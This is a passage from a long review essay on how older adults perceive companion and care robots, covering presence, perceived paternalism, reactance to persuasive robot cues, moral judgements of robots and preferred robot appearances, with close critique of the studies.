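Sorell and Draper call this effect presence. Something has presence if having it there stops you feeling alone, which a mop doesn't do. They suggest that a familiar cuddly toy will probably stop a child feeling alone, even if years of handling have turned it into a lump of cloth, but that a familiar bed probably won't. An ordinary television doesn't have presence, because people don't interact with it.

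The robotic seal Paro has presence, but Sorell and Draper think a robot like the Care-O-bot has a more sophisticated kind. The Care-O-bot moves around with its owner, seems to take an interest in what she is doing, prompts her and responds to her commands. When she watches television, it can position itself near her and appear to watch the screen.

They call the Care-O-bot humanoid, but they use the word broadly, for an upright robot that does several jobs and usually has a simple or cartoon-like face, some way of communicating and perhaps arms. Its sophisticated presence comes almost entirely from what it does rather than how it looks. A box on wheels that followed its owner and talked to her would have most of that presence. Their argument therefore supports a mobile, responsive robot more clearly than a human-looking one, although a head and a face might make it easier to see what the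 robot is attending to.

Older people who spent a short time with the Care-O-bot in an experimental smart home felt its presence, and some could imagine becoming attached to it. Evidence from other robots is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of a human shape. An exploratory comparison in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (2026), a review of studies with older people, suggests that robots with bodies may ease loneliness somewhat more than conversational programs without them. According to the review, nobody knows which features create the sense of companionship. Some people get a sense of company even from a device with hardly any body. In a voice assistant study described in the review, lonelier people were more likely to greet the device as they would a person, and those who did so tended to become less lonely.

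*Humanoid Robot–Assisted Support for Health Care in Older Adults* (2026), a review of 59 studies, reports that humanoids often increased social interaction and sometimes reduced loneliness, though the benefits may fade. The review included only humanoids, so it doesn't show whether a robot cat would have worked as well.

Giving a robot sight and memory may do less than expected to strengthen people's sense of being with someone. Sievers and Russwinkel (2026) tested this with talking robots in *How to express social presence*. Sight made a statistically significant difference on only one of seven questions about this sense, and memory significantly affected only how disturbing people found the robot.

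Sorell and Draper think a companion robot must have presence, but that presence is far from enough to make it a carer. A cuddly toy may comfort a child with a fever, but it can't notice the fever or fetch a doctor. The Care-O-bot can do more, but Sorell and Draper aren't convinced that one expensive humanoid is the right way to provide care. They think care is more likely to work with a mixture of ordinary aids, such as alarms and video calls, and simpler robots, only some of which need presence.

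A robot's presence also doesn't settle what role it is meant to play. Sorell and Draper compare the Care-O-bot to the paid companions of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England, who lived with their employers and might hear their secrets, but whose own wishes counted for little. They also compare it to a servant, who follows orders and keeps household matters private, and to a nurse, who has her own ideas about how much help to give. No robot can play all these roles at once. For example, if the owner mentions that she has stopped taking her tablets, a servant would say nothing, but a nurse might speak up.

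Jenkins and Draper want designers to define the robot's role clearly. They ask whether it is an extension of the health professionals or a companion that may legitimately withhold information from those professionals. But an owner who has never read the designers' answer must work out the robot's role herself, and its appearance is one of the first clues she has.

### When company feels like supervision

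Sorell and Draper value privacy partly because people need to be unobserved to find out what they can still do. Someone trying the stairs for the first time since a fall, for example, may not want an audience. A robot with presence is a kind of audience, even if it records nothing. But how watched people feel can be a poor guide to how closely anyone is monitoring them, since a sensor behind the skirting board could record everything without having any presence.

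Sorell and Draper acknowledge that some people find home monitoring "Orwellian", but argue that it differs from state surveillance. A state watches people to protect the public, and may arrest them as a result. Home monitoring is meant to benefit the person monitored, normally starts with their consent, and leads to rescue or treatment. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the two are wrong in the same way. It is a weaker reply to someone who simply dislikes having the robot there, and the intention to benefit her doesn't answer the charge of paternalism, because paternalists also intend to benefit people.

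Some of the unease may come from never having met a robot. In *Exploratory Research With a Health Consumer Group on Social Robot Use* (2025), members of an advisory panel who had come across humanoids or Paro didn't find them scary, but they warned that the average older person might be scared on first meeting a humanoid. A 66-year-old man said it could seem "sort of big brotherish". The panel was small, and its members were guessing at other people's reactions. *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* (2026) summarises a comparison between Ameca, a very realistic humanoid, and a virtual character on a screen. Ameca engaged participants more emotionally, but its human-like appearance made some of them uncomfortable.

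### Four devices in a virtual living room

Pemberton and colleagues directly studied how a device's form affects the role older people give it. Their 13 participants came to a business school in Manchester and sat, without headsets, inside a panoramic image of a living room. The simulated home had motion sensors, a pill dispenser, a bed sensor and one of four assistants with the same functions. The researchers called these House, a bodiless voice that sounded as if the building were talking; Alexa, a speaker that flashed as it spoke; Kitty, a robotic cat that nodded; and Ziggy, a humanoid.

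Each person used two of the four devices, in randomly assigned pairs, and did four short tasks with each. In half of the eight tasks, the person spoke first. They asked whether they had taken their asthma medicine, whether any windows were open and how long they had slept, and told the device to call a caregiver after a fall. In the other half, the device spoke first. It made the remarks about a lazy Sunday and frequent trips to the toilet, interrupted the person in the bathroom over suspected dehydration, and reminded them of a doctor's appointment while they were chatting over breakfast.

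Participants said what they were thinking as they went along, and then a researcher interviewed them about the devices. Sessions averaged 76 minutes. None of the devices overruled anyone, so the study is about perceived paternalism, the sense of being nagged or supervised, not robots that take decisions away from people.

### Carer, Warden, Pet or Tool

Pemberton and colleagues sorted the reactions along two dimensions. One is what they call relationship tolerance, meaning how willing someone is to have a social or emotional relationship with the device. The other is whether the person feels that the device reduces their autonomy or leaves it intact. Together these give four roles:

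| | Device seems to reduce the user's autonomy | Device seems to preserve or increase it |
|---|---|---|
| **Open to a relationship** | Carer: Kitty, Ziggy | Pet: Kitty, Alexa |
| **Not open to a relationship** | Warden: Ziggy, House | Tool: Alexa, House |

A Carer is welcome company but slightly controlling. A Warden monitors and directs people who don't want its company. A Pet keeps someone company without interfering. People use a Tool for its job and otherwise ignore it.

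Every device appears twice because Pemberton and colleagues treat a role as a person's interpretation, which can change with the situation, rather than a fixed property of the machine. Someone might see Ziggy as a carer when it calls for help after a fall and as a warden when it mentions the toilet, though this is a guess because the paper doesn't break the roles down by task. People also differ in how much company they want from a machine, so two people could watch the same robot do the same thing and give it different roles.

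Ziggy appears only in the left-hand column, as a Carer or a Warden. According to the framework, people who welcome a humanoid feel cared for and those who do not welcome one feel supervised, but both groups feel that they have given up some control. If that's right, making a humanoid friendlier might change its role from Warden to Carer, but not to Pet or Tool. This implication depends on what a handful of people said about Ziggy.

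### The evidence about Ziggy

Seven people used Ziggy, six women and one man. Alice, 70, called it "a remote carer, he has your best interests at heart". Jenny, 66, had also used House and preferred Ziggy because it gave her a sense of having someone else there, which is almost exactly what Sorell and Draper mean by presence. Clara found Ziggy a useful support. Olivia could imagine it as a companion, as long as it moved around as instructed.

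Sarah, who is 66 and works full-time, found the robot "threatening because you don't know what he's going to do". Alice had reservations too, and wanted Ziggy to be less "in your face". Her comments show how one person can see the same robot as both a carer and something close to a warden. She could find it overbearing without doubting that it was meant to help.

Some of the harshest comments about Ziggy come from Peter, who is 69. He called it creepy, disliked its lifelike movement and thought no robot in the house should be so sophisticated. But according to the paper's table, Peter was paired with House and Kitty, so he shouldn't have used Ziggy. He also compares Kitty with Alexa, which he didn't use in the study and doesn't list among the devices he owns. Sarah makes a similar comparison between Ziggy and Alexa, but she has an Alexa at home. Pemberton and colleagues don't explain these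 discrepancies. Peter may have seen pictures of the other devices, or the table or the attribution of the quotations may be wrong.

Excluding Peter's, the published comments on Ziggy are mostly favourable. Jenny and Clara liked it, Olivia liked it with a condition, Alice was undecided and Sarah was against it. These comments are hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which states that "humanoid robots fit the Warden role, offering oversight without attachment". Pemberton and colleagues read the complete transcripts, which may contain more complaints than they quote. But a few quotations can't show how common each view was, and the paper gives no count, so the published evidence supports little more than the claim that some people saw the humanoid as a warden.

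It's also unclear how much of the unease came from Ziggy's human shape. Sarah objected to not knowing what it would do, Alice objected to how close and insistent it was, and Olivia's condition was about where it went. These concerns are about movement and control. None of the three blamed the human-like body, but it could still be part of the cause, because people may expect a robot with arms and a face to be capable of more and so find it harder to predict.

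Comparing Ziggy with Kitty is the best way to isolate the effect of body shape, because Pemberton and colleagues describe both robots as able to approach people, follow them around and track them with their gaze. Participants found it easier to accept being followed by something like a pet, since real pets also follow their owners. This is the study's strongest hint that appearance itself matters, because people seem to have interpreted much the same behaviour differently. But only Sarah and Clara used both robots, and they disagreed about Ziggy.

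The tasks also complicate these comparisons. There were eight tasks, four for each device, so it seems that nobody saw both of their devices do the same things. If one device calls for help after you fall and the other asks about your bowels, you may well prefer the first whatever it looks like. Random pairing would even this out in a large study, but 13 people are too few for that.

### Two meanings of autonomy

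A more basic problem with the framework is that Pemberton and colleagues use "autonomy" in two senses. When they introduce their results, it means how much independent action people expect from the robot, but when they explain the finished framework, it means the user's autonomy.

A robot that acts independently can leave its user with less autonomy, as when a device interrupts someone in the bathroom. The Warden is therefore a low-autonomy role only in the sense that the user has little autonomy. Yet Pemberton and colleagues class Kitty as a low-autonomy Carer partly because it comforts people without acting independently, which concerns the robot's autonomy rather than the user's. Judged by the user's autonomy, Kitty would be a Pet, because a robot cat that never acts on its own initiative should not reduce its owner's autonomy.

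The quotations raise the same doubt about whether Kitty is a Carer. One of the comments cited in support of that role is Peter's remark that Kitty simulates a relationship with a pet. Clara's wish for a more cat-like cat is used as evidence for both the Carer and Pet roles. If Kitty is only a Pet, Ziggy is the only device left in the Carer category. That would sharpen the contrast between the humanoid and the cat, but the contrast would rest on evidence from even fewer people.

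Relationship tolerance is also ambiguous. Pemberton and colleagues define it as the person's own inclination, but they also write that some devices brought out more of it than others. If people have this trait before they meet the robot, their own attitudes, rather than Ziggy's body, determine whether they see a carer or a warden. If the device produces it, a designer could change how people see Ziggy by changing its body. The data can't separate these explanations because nobody measured how participants felt about relationships with machines before they met one.

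The interview may also have encouraged people to think in terms of relationships. The researchers asked participants to define their relationship with the device and describe its role in their lives, although they had known it for less than two hours and it had no such role. Even someone who thought of Ziggy as just a device with a face would have had to come up with an answer.

### Who took part, and for how long

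The 13 participants had an average age of 65. Six were still working, and only four lived alone. Sorell and Draper were thinking of frail and isolated people when they wrote about presence, and Anthony Niemiec, who uses ElliQ, is an 88-year-old widower. A healthy woman with a full-time job would gain very little from a robot that asks about her toilet visits and may well find it insulting, but someone who recently spent a night on the bathroom floor might be glad of the question.

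In the Finnish interviews about robot nurses and forced medication, the more capable residents felt most threatened. This gives some reason to suspect that Pemberton and colleagues' participants saw these devices as more like wardens than frailer people would. The opposite could also be true, because people who depend on a robot have more to fear from it.

None of the participants lived with a device. They met Ziggy as a moving image in a room that wasn't theirs, and its reports about sleep and medicine didn't describe their own. Some expected to get used to a device following them around. They might have, or they might have found repeated remarks about their activity much harder to take than the first. The interviews took place between April and June 2023 and used scripted devices, so they also don't show how people would react to a robot that can answer when they object.

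This study of first impressions shows that older people can see quite different roles in devices with the same functions, and that they can find a humanoid caring or threatening. It can't establish how common each reaction is or whether the human shape caused it.

### Feeling watched without a human shape

Pemberton and colleagues also class House as a Warden, although it has no body. If they are right, a device doesn't need a human form to seem like a Warden. Their evidence is thin, because none of the people they quote calls House controlling. Jenny said it didn't feel particularly natural and Peter found it too abstract, which are complaints about too little presence. The classification seems to be the researchers' own interpretation, based on House monitoring people.

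Better evidence comes from people who lived with sensors. *Renegotiating autonomy and safety* (Detels, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 older adults for more than a year after engineers fitted their homes with devices such as fall detectors, smoke alarms and mattresses that track heart rate and breathing. Nothing in the system looked human, and its alerts went to relatives or professional carers.

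People still behaved as if someone were watching them. Several unplugged the mattress after false alarms woke their children. One man began cooking on a lower heat to avoid setting off the smoke alarm. Others kept using devices they thought were useless because the data reassured their families. Detels and colleagues conclude that residents were managing what their relatives could see of them. People behave the same way around a warden, though here a mattress was part of the monitoring.

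Monitoring can also feel like care when the device has no human-like body. *I had eyes on me to help me* reports interviews with people with mild cognitive impairment who had sensors at home that tracked their walking. One 70-year-old woman felt more secure because it seemed as if somebody was watching over her. Others stopped walking around undressed. In both cases, people were thinking more about who might be watching than about the sensor. *Emerging Technologies and Vulnerabilities in Older Adults Without Cognitive Impairments*, a review of interview studies, likewise found that monitoring made people feel protected but also uncomfortably watched.

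Neither the Carer nor the Warden needs a human body, and a device's role can change while its body stays the same. Towards the end of the study by Detels and colleagues, engineers connected the mattress to a phone app, and residents could see their own sleep and heart data for the first time. One man had felt that the mattress was only there for his son, but now that the information was going to him as well, he was getting something out of it too.

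This is a problem for one of Pemberton and colleagues' main recommendations, to let people choose their robot's appearance and style, for example with a warm "Carer" mode or a plain "Tool" mode. The choice is worth having, but a robot in Tool mode could go on sending the same reports to the same daughter. Pemberton and colleagues also observe that the playfulness of a pet made constant monitoring and data collection more acceptable. They present this as an advantage, but it could equally be a concern, because people might agree to more monitoring from a robot cat than from a humanoid without having thought any harder about who sees the data. A robot that looks like a warden at least makes part of its function visible.

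A human form might still make people feel more watched, even if they can feel watched without one. An older experiment gives some reason to doubt that a visible, moving body has this effect. In *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors*, Caine, Šabanović and Carter asked 18 people aged 69 to 88 to prepare a surprise party for a caregiver who, in the story, was monitoring them. Six did it in front of a camera on the wall, six with a stationary robot and six with a robot that followed them around. Both robots carried cameras. The researchers expected people to hide the most from the robot that followed them, because it was so obviously monitoring them.

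Four of the six people with the wall camera hid things from it, for example by covering the lens or holding flowers behind their backs, while only one person in each robot group did anything similar. With so few people, this could be chance, and the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The robot was also a low platform on wheels that looked nothing like a person, and some participants may have thought it was too close to the floor to see much.

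In a questionnaire, people expected to feel much less comfortable having sex in a home with the wall camera or the stationary robot, but the mobile robot made hardly any difference. Caine and colleagues suggest that they may have thought they could tell it to leave the room. If so, a mobile robot has one advantage over a fixed sensor, since its owner can see where it is and send it somewhere else. Being able to send Ziggy away might also have eased some of Sarah's and Olivia's worries about it. Ziggy came when people called it, but none of the eight tasks involved sending it away.

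## Whether human-like cues make advice feel like pressure

Too few people met Ziggy to show whether some felt supervised because of its human shape. Researchers can test this better with experiments that give everyone the same advice and change only the face, voice or movement that comes with it. Most of these experiments measure psychological reactance, the anger people feel and the counter-arguments they form when they sense a threat to their freedom to choose.

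### What reactance is

The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory of psychological reactance in 1966. It holds that when someone threatens a freedom people believe they have, they want it back, and they may even do the opposite of what that person wants. For example, a thirsty woman may be about to pour herself a glass of water when her robot tells her that she must drink more. She may then leave the glass empty because drinking would feel like obeying.

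Researchers usually measure reactance as a combination of anger and negative thoughts. Participants rate how irritated or angry a message made them and write down what they thought. Neither measure is enough on its own, since someone may be angry only because the robot is too loud. Similarly, someone who answers a reminder to drink water with "I've already had two glasses" is objecting but may not feel threatened.

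Reactance is also different from refusal. A man can take his tablet angrily or ignore the reminder calmly, so a robot's success rate is a poor measure of how much pressure people felt. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), a robot tried 36 times to persuade people to shift resources from one option to another, and succeeded 22 times. It succeeded in nine of twelve attempts when it wore clothes and had what the researchers call self-knowledge, and in six of twelve when it had neither. These are too few attempts to show that appearance mattered. Even a clear difference would not have shown whether the clothed robot was more convincing or just harder to refuse.

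Perceived paternalism overlaps with reactance, but someone can feel patronised without wanting to resist. An older person who has given up objecting to the robot's reminders might score low on reactance and still feel that the robot treats her like a child.

### Why a reminder can be insulting

Politeness theory assumes that everybody has "face", a public image they want others to respect. People want others to think well of them and to leave them free to act. Asking "Have you had lunch?" can threaten both wants, because it interrupts the person and hints that they might have forgotten. Friends soften such questions with a joke or an excuse.

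Łukasik, Tobis and colleagues (2018) used this theory in *Could Robots Help Older People with Age-Related Nutritional Problems?* to explain the results of a survey in five European countries. They showed a photograph of the robot Kompaï to 126 people aged 65 or over and 126 younger people, and asked what such a robot should do for an older person's diet.

| The robot should... | Older people who agreed | Younger people who agreed |
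|---|---|---|
| Give advice on healthy eating | 77.8% | 83.3% |
| Monitor how much the owner eats and drinks | 69.8% | 73.0% |
| Remind the owner of mealtimes or to drink | 67.5% | 89.2% |

Only the gap on reminders was statistically significant. This doesn't quite fit politeness theory, because advice and monitoring also threaten face. Łukasik and colleagues respond that a reminder can sound like an order, that people may find it hard to accept needing one for something as basic as eating, and that agreeing to it can feel like admitting defeat.

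That is plausible, but the older people also tended to answer with their own homes in mind, while the younger ones were thinking about somebody else. The mix of countries differed too. The younger group included 56 Polish respondents and no French ones, while the older group included 35 Polish and 13 French. About two thirds of the older people still wanted the reminders, so the survey hardly shows that reminders are offensive in general.

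Łukasik and colleagues suggest educating older people about malnutrition and dehydration so that they see why regular meals and drinks matter. But they acknowledge that the older people in the survey were independent and might not have connected the reminders with their own needs. If so, many of those who turned the reminders down may have judged correctly that they could eat and drink regularly without them.

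Everyone in the survey saw the same robot, so the results can't show whether its appearance mattered. Politeness theory gives a reason to think it might, since face depends on what others think of you, and a reminder from a robot with eyes can sound more like an opinion.

### Experiments that disagree

Researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology have tested this idea repeatedly. Roubroeks, Ham and Midden (2010) reported in *The Dominant Robot* that threatening robots cause reactance, especially when the robot's goals differ from the user's. The following year they published an online experiment in which people read advice on saving energy with a washing machine. Some saw only the text, while others also saw a still picture of a robot or a short film of the same robot.

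People felt more reactance when the advice came with the picture or the film than when they read the text alone. Controlling language also increased reactance. The still picture's effect is striking because the robot in it did nothing. But the experiment compared a robot with no robot, so it doesn't show that a human-like robot would have annoyed people more than a robot cat.

Later work from Eindhoven found a different result. *The Influence of Social Cues and Controlling Language on Agent's Expertise, Sociability* (Ghazali, Ham and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which an agent tried to get players to change their choices, using more or less controlling language and different social cues. In the team's work on reactance that year, people responded less negatively to controlling language when the agent behaved more socially.

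*The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* (2018) compared two versions of a social robot with an artificial agent that wasn't a robot. The minimal version had a human-like face, spoke and blinked. The enhanced version also moved its head, changed its facial expression and put emotion into its voice. People showed more reactance when there were more social cues, and the effect was stronger among those who felt involved in the task.

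*Poker Face Influence* (2018) compared persuasive text, a robot with minimal cues and the same robot with enhanced cues in a decision-making game. The minimal robot provoked the least reactance. An exploratory analysis also suggested that people felt less reactance towards a robot of the other gender. *Assessing the effect of persuasive robots interactive social cues* (2019) studied cues that respond to the user, such as copying the person's head movements and giving well-timed praise. The robot with the most cues provoked less reactance, but people were no more likely to do what it suggested.

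| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What gave less reactance |
|---|---|---|
| Washing-machine advice, 2011 | Text alone, with a picture or with a film of a robot | Text alone |
| Game with controlling language, 2017 | Wording and social cues | Social cues, when the wording was controlling |
| *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* | Fewer or more expressive cues | Fewer cues |
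| *Poker Face Influence* | Text, minimal robot, expressive robot | Minimal robot |
| *Assessing the effect of persuasive robots interactive social cues* | Number of cues that respond to the user | More cues |

The washing-machine experiment and *Poker Face Influence* are the hardest to reconcile. Plain text did best in the first, but a robot with a face did better than text in the second. So adding a face doesn't always make advice feel more like pressure.

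### Why the results might conflict

Wording matters. "You have to drink something now" is harder to refuse than "there's water on the table if you want it". Its effect may also depend on the robot's manner. Perhaps a friendly face helps people take a rude sentence kindly but doesn't improve one that was already polite. This would fit the 2017 result, though it's a guess made after the fact.

A robot may also have less right to give orders than a person. Babel et al. (2024) summarise research on robots that ask people to make way for them. In that research, commands sometimes led to reactance, and people said they would rather comply with a human in the same position. Politeness isn't a simple remedy. Lumer and Buschmeier (2022) note that some researchers question whether robots should use human politeness strategies at all, and that how people want a robot to talk seems to differ from how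 they expect it to.

Whether advice feels like pressure could depend more on the robot's goal than on its face. If a woman wants to take her heart tablets but sometimes forgets, a reminder helps her do what she already wants. If she has decided to have a second glass of wine, advice against it opposes what she wants. *The Dominant Robot* suggests that people are especially likely to resist in the second case. The finding about involvement is consistent with this, and it's also a reason to interpret all of these experiments carefully. Few people care as much about a washing machine or a game as they do about their own bodies, so a real companion robot might provoke much stronger feelings than a laboratory robot does.

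I find the kind of cue the most convincing explanation for the later results.

The expressive robots of 2018 displayed emotions of their own, while the 2019 robot responded to what the person was doing. A robot that pulls faces at your choices seems to be judging them, but one that nods when you nod seems to be paying attention. If that's right, counting social cues is a mistake, because some put pressure on people and others make the robot seem attentive. This explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment that varies both kinds of cue in the same task.

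Even the minimal robot of 2018 had a human-like face, so those experiments are better evidence about how much a face should move than about whether a robot should have one. Agents with no human shape can try to persuade people without causing much resentment. *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026) tested four-legged virtual agents that tried to influence how people dealt with rubbish, feeding and smartphone use. Average reactance ranged from 1.81 to 2.88 out of 7, with no significant difference between the agents' ways of behaving. But the reported comparisons are between those behaviours, so they can't show that a humanoid would have done worse.

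Expectations are another possible cause. People may expect human tact from a human-like robot and resent it more when it blunders. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* supports the first part of this, since people expected more human-like explanations from robots that looked more human. They also expected a good deal of human-like explanation from the machine-like robots, perhaps because the study introduced all of the robots as acting on their own in a household. If so, a robot's behavior can raise expectations even when its appearance doesn't.

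### When a supportive robot interrupts

An experiment with the robot Pepper shows that problems can arise without any change in appearance. For *The Impact of Conversational Delivery Styles on Perceived Autonomy during Collaborative Ideation*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Seo (2026) had 20 pairs of students spend 12 minutes with Pepper thinking up ways to improve campus life. A language model produced Pepper's side of the conversation. Seo told the model to be direct, pushy and commanding with half the pairs, and warm, patient and encouraging with the others. Pepper also spoke more slowly and quietly to the second group.

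The students felt slightly more pressured or controlled with the supportive robot. This feeling, called frustration of autonomy, averaged 2.43 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.03 with the assertive robot (p = 0.050, d = 0.64). The two groups were almost identical in their satisfaction with their autonomy (3.76 and 3.73) and in the number of ideas they came up with.

Seo blames the timing of Pepper's remarks. Pepper answered when the students addressed it, but it also spoke after ten seconds of silence, every three minutes, and whenever its software classified them as struggling. Pairs with the supportive robot talked more slowly and paused more, which triggered it to speak. When one student said "what do you think about" and stopped to think, Pepper interrupted with "I understand your concern". Another student put Pepper off by saying "okay we can maybe do that later pepper".

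This is a believable account of why a kind robot might be irritating, but the evidence for it is thin. The result is exactly at the usual threshold for significance, and the calculation treats the 40 students as independent although each pair shared a conversation, which probably makes the result look stronger than it is. Seo gives examples of interruptions but doesn't count them for each style. The slower voice may also have annoyed the students. Seo also suggests that students used to ChatGPT found Pepper old-fashioned and wanted it to act like a plain tool.

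Still, a robot that talks kindly at the wrong moment is a familiar problem. Before any robot had spoken to them, some of the people Łukasik and colleagues surveyed warned that one could become a burden by reminding them too often or interfering at a bad time. Makers can also fix the timing and frequency of reminders more easily than they can change a robot's face.

### Judging what a robot decides

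A robot's looks might also affect whether people think it was right to step in. Researchers have studied this using the "uncanny valley", the idea that people find a robot creepy when it looks almost human. In *Moral Uncanny Valley*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021) asked whether people also judge creepy robots' decisions less favorably.

Participants read dilemmas in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save others. A picture beside the text showed the decision-maker as a man, Honda's humanoid robot Asimo, the android Sonny from the film *I, Robot*, or "iClooney", a blend of Sonny and a human face. Participants rated how moral the decision was from 1 to 7. The first experiment had 150 visitors to a Finnish library and the second had 398 people online.

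People judged the same decisions as less moral when they came from Sonny or iClooney than when they came from the man or Asimo, by an average of roughly 0.7 points in the library and 0.4 online. The gap didn't depend reliably on whether the decision was to sacrifice someone. Asimo has a head, arms and legs, yet people judged it about as kindly as the man. They judged the other two robots more harshly because of their nearly human faces, so the result is more of a warning about robots like Nadine than about robots like Pepper.

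In a follow-up, *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023), 624 people online saw full-body photographs of four robots and a human. Participants rated the creepy robots lower than the human and a pleasant-looking robot for sacrificing someone, but higher for declining to. The differences were small, about a third of a point. One of the two creepy robots looked very mechanical, so a robot can seem creepy without looking human.

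The researchers also asked beforehand how moral each one looked. People expected least of the most human-like robot, and its decision to sacrifice someone was the only one that matched their expectations. The researchers suggest that the fit between a robot's looks and its behaviour may matter more than how human it is, but say this needs confirming. In a second experiment with 221 library visitors, computer-generated faces had no effect. Earlier tests had found that those images didn't reliably seem uncanny.

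This pattern may not carry over to daily life, because sacrificing a stranger is very different from mentioning a missed dose, and the participants were judging a decision about someone else, not feeling pressure themselves. If it did, people would give a creepy robot more credit for leaving them alone and more blame for interfering, which would make it a poor choice for repeatedly reminding anyone to take their tablets.

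In a master's thesis from Helsinki, *Do Cute Nursing Robots Get a Free Pass?*, Lukin (2020) gave 214 people a story about a robot nurse and a patient who refuses medicine. Each person also saw one picture of the robot Pepper, with its face altered to look cute, average or not cute. Participants disapproved more when the robot used force, but its face made no significant difference to their judgements.

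This experiment was not a strong test of whether a sweet face excuses a robot for forcing medicine on people. The picture was at the top of the page, above the story and questions, so participants could scroll past it, and two said they hadn't immediately connected it with the robot in the story. All three faces were also versions of Pepper, so the thesis provides some evidence about cuteness but very little about whether a nurse robot should look human.

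### Whether people feel less free

Reactance and moral judgement are both indirect ways of getting at autonomy. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2025), in *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*, looked for studies that measured it more directly, either as people's feeling that they were acting by their own choice or as their "sense of agency", the feeling of controlling their actions and what follows from them. They found 22 studies, of which only four dealt with human-likeness:

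- People had a stronger sense of agency when working with a human or a human-like robot than with a simple motor.
- People who saw a care robot in a video as more human-like also tended to report more autonomy.
- People's sense of agency was the same whether a human or a robot gave them instructions, and highest when nobody did.
- In interviews about companion robots for older adults, people said that a humanoid appearance could increase or decrease autonomy, depending on their preferences and on whether the robot seemed paternalistic.

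Glawe and colleagues conclude that there is no clear effect. If anything, the first two findings favour human-like robots, but neither is strong evidence about care. The first concerns the sense of agency, which researchers often measure by having someone press a key and estimate how soon a tone follows. That task is very different from deciding whether to have a drink. The second finding is a correlation, and people may see a robot as more human because they already feel comfortable with it.

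The interviews are the most relevant of the four and the review's only evidence for a link between humanoid looks and paternalism. But Glawe and colleagues list the robots in that study as ElliQ, Vector and Biscuit, none of which is a humanoid, so the participants were probably judging a humanoid they had to imagine.

Other findings in the review suggest that small details of a robot's behaviour can affect how free people feel. People felt a stronger sense of agency when a robot made eye contact than when it looked away, while its facial expression made no difference. In a study of delivery robots, people felt more in control when the robot displayed its own planned path. They felt less in control when it displayed the path it expected them to take, and felt pressure to follow that path although nobody had told them to. A companion robot that tells someone "you'll be wanting your nap now"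 could have a similar effect, whatever it looks like.

### Hardly anyone was old

None of the experiments on reactance focused on older people. The average age in the four moral uncanny valley experiments ranged from about 34 to 40, although the library samples included some people in their seventies. Lukin's participants averaged 28, and Seo's were all students. Only the survey by Łukasik and colleagues and the interviews about ElliQ, Vector and Biscuit included many older people. Survey respondents gave opinions about a photograph, and the interviews used videos.

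Age could easily change the results. A woman of 80 may hear a reminder about lunch as a comment on her memory, while a student has no reason to hear advice about a washing machine that way. But she may also find the reminder more useful and mind it less. If she needs longer to find a word, a robot that treats ten seconds of silence as a request for help will interrupt her more often than it interrupted the students in Delft.

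## Which forms older people prefer, and why

Several research teams have asked older people what a robot should look like, usually after showing them a video. In two surveys with closely related questionnaires, respondents favoured different forms.

In *Needs and Preferences of Middle-Aged and Older Adults in Taiwan*, Chiu, Hsieh and Li (2021) showed 240 people a film about companion robots and asked which appearance they would like. In *Identifying Preferred Appearance and Functional Requirements of Aged Care Robots*, Chiu, Lo and colleagues (2023) adapted the 2021 questionnaire for 103 Chinese immigrants aged 60 or over in New Zealand.

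| Preferred appearance | Taiwan | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 39.2% | 32.0% |
| Human adult | 30.0% | 41.7% |
| Human infant | 17.9% | 19.4% |
| Something else | 8.9% | 5.8% |

No form won a majority in New Zealand or Taiwan. In New Zealand, 43 people chose the adult and 33 the animal, a gap that chance could easily produce in a sample of this size. The Taiwanese survey accepted anyone aged 45 or over, so many respondents weren't old. Of the 82 aged 65 or over, 29 chose an animal, 18 an adult and 18 an infant. Gender made a clearer difference in Taiwan, where 42.6% of men chose the adult form but only 25.0% of women did.

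The New Zealand paper describes its result as consistent with the Taiwanese one, but in Taiwan the animal form ranked first. In 2021, Chiu's team wrote that most studies found older people preferred less human-looking robots, but in 2023 they cited work by Prakash and Rogers in which older adults had a stronger preference for human-like robots than younger adults did. Both could be right, because older people can like human-like robots more than younger people do and still like less human-looking ones best. The Robot Report's *Humanoid robots don’t provoke fear in older people, finds German study* (2020) describes a study from Jena in which older people liked robots more the more humanoid they were.

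The difference between Taiwan and New Zealand may partly reflect what people wanted the robot to do. The Taiwanese questionnaire covered robots alongside pets, as companions for later life, and the most popular functions were entertainments such as singing, dancing and storytelling. The New Zealand respondents most wanted help with housework (83.5%), translation (76.7%) and health monitoring (75.7%). A cat's shape seems to suit a companion better than a housekeeper or an interpreter. This is a guess, as neither survey recorded people's reasons.

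### Sixteen people who gave their reasons

Coghlan, Waycott and colleagues (2021), in *Dignity, Autonomy, and Style of Company*, did ask. They interviewed 12 women and four men, aged 65 to 89, who lived alone in an Australian city. All were largely self-sufficient, with a little help from the local council, such as weekly cleaning. The interviewers first asked what kind of human company each person liked. Then they showed three videos of about a minute each, always in this order:

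- **ElliQ**, the lamp-shaped talking assistant, reminds an active older woman about events and suggests a video call.
- **Vector**, a small toylike vehicle with blinking green eyes, roams around a home and gives someone a fist bump with its mechanical arm.
- **Biscuit**, a furry robotic dog, wags its tail and moves its ears when care-home residents stroke it. It doesn't walk, talk or give advice.

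These are the interviews that Glawe and colleagues reviewed, and none of the robots was humanoid. People found ElliQ human-like because of its voice and because it would speak first, so the study is better evidence about human-like behaviour than about a human-like body.

People's reactions to a talking robot tended to reflect how much company they wanted. Nearly everyone who welcomed conversation from the companion robot ElliQ had told the interviewers they were lonely. Beth, 80, who was lonely and would sit in her front yard in her wheelchair hoping to chat with passers-by, liked the idea of ElliQ's chatter breaking the silence. Gwen, 89, had been a loner all her life and disliked the chatter. A robot that talks less might suit someone like Gwen better, whatever its shape.

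**Control.** Lisa, 68, called ElliQ's reminders nagging, and others called the robot invasive. Brianne, 74, thought ElliQ might drive her to take an axe to it. She was happy to look things up on Google but objected to a machine deciding when she needed information.

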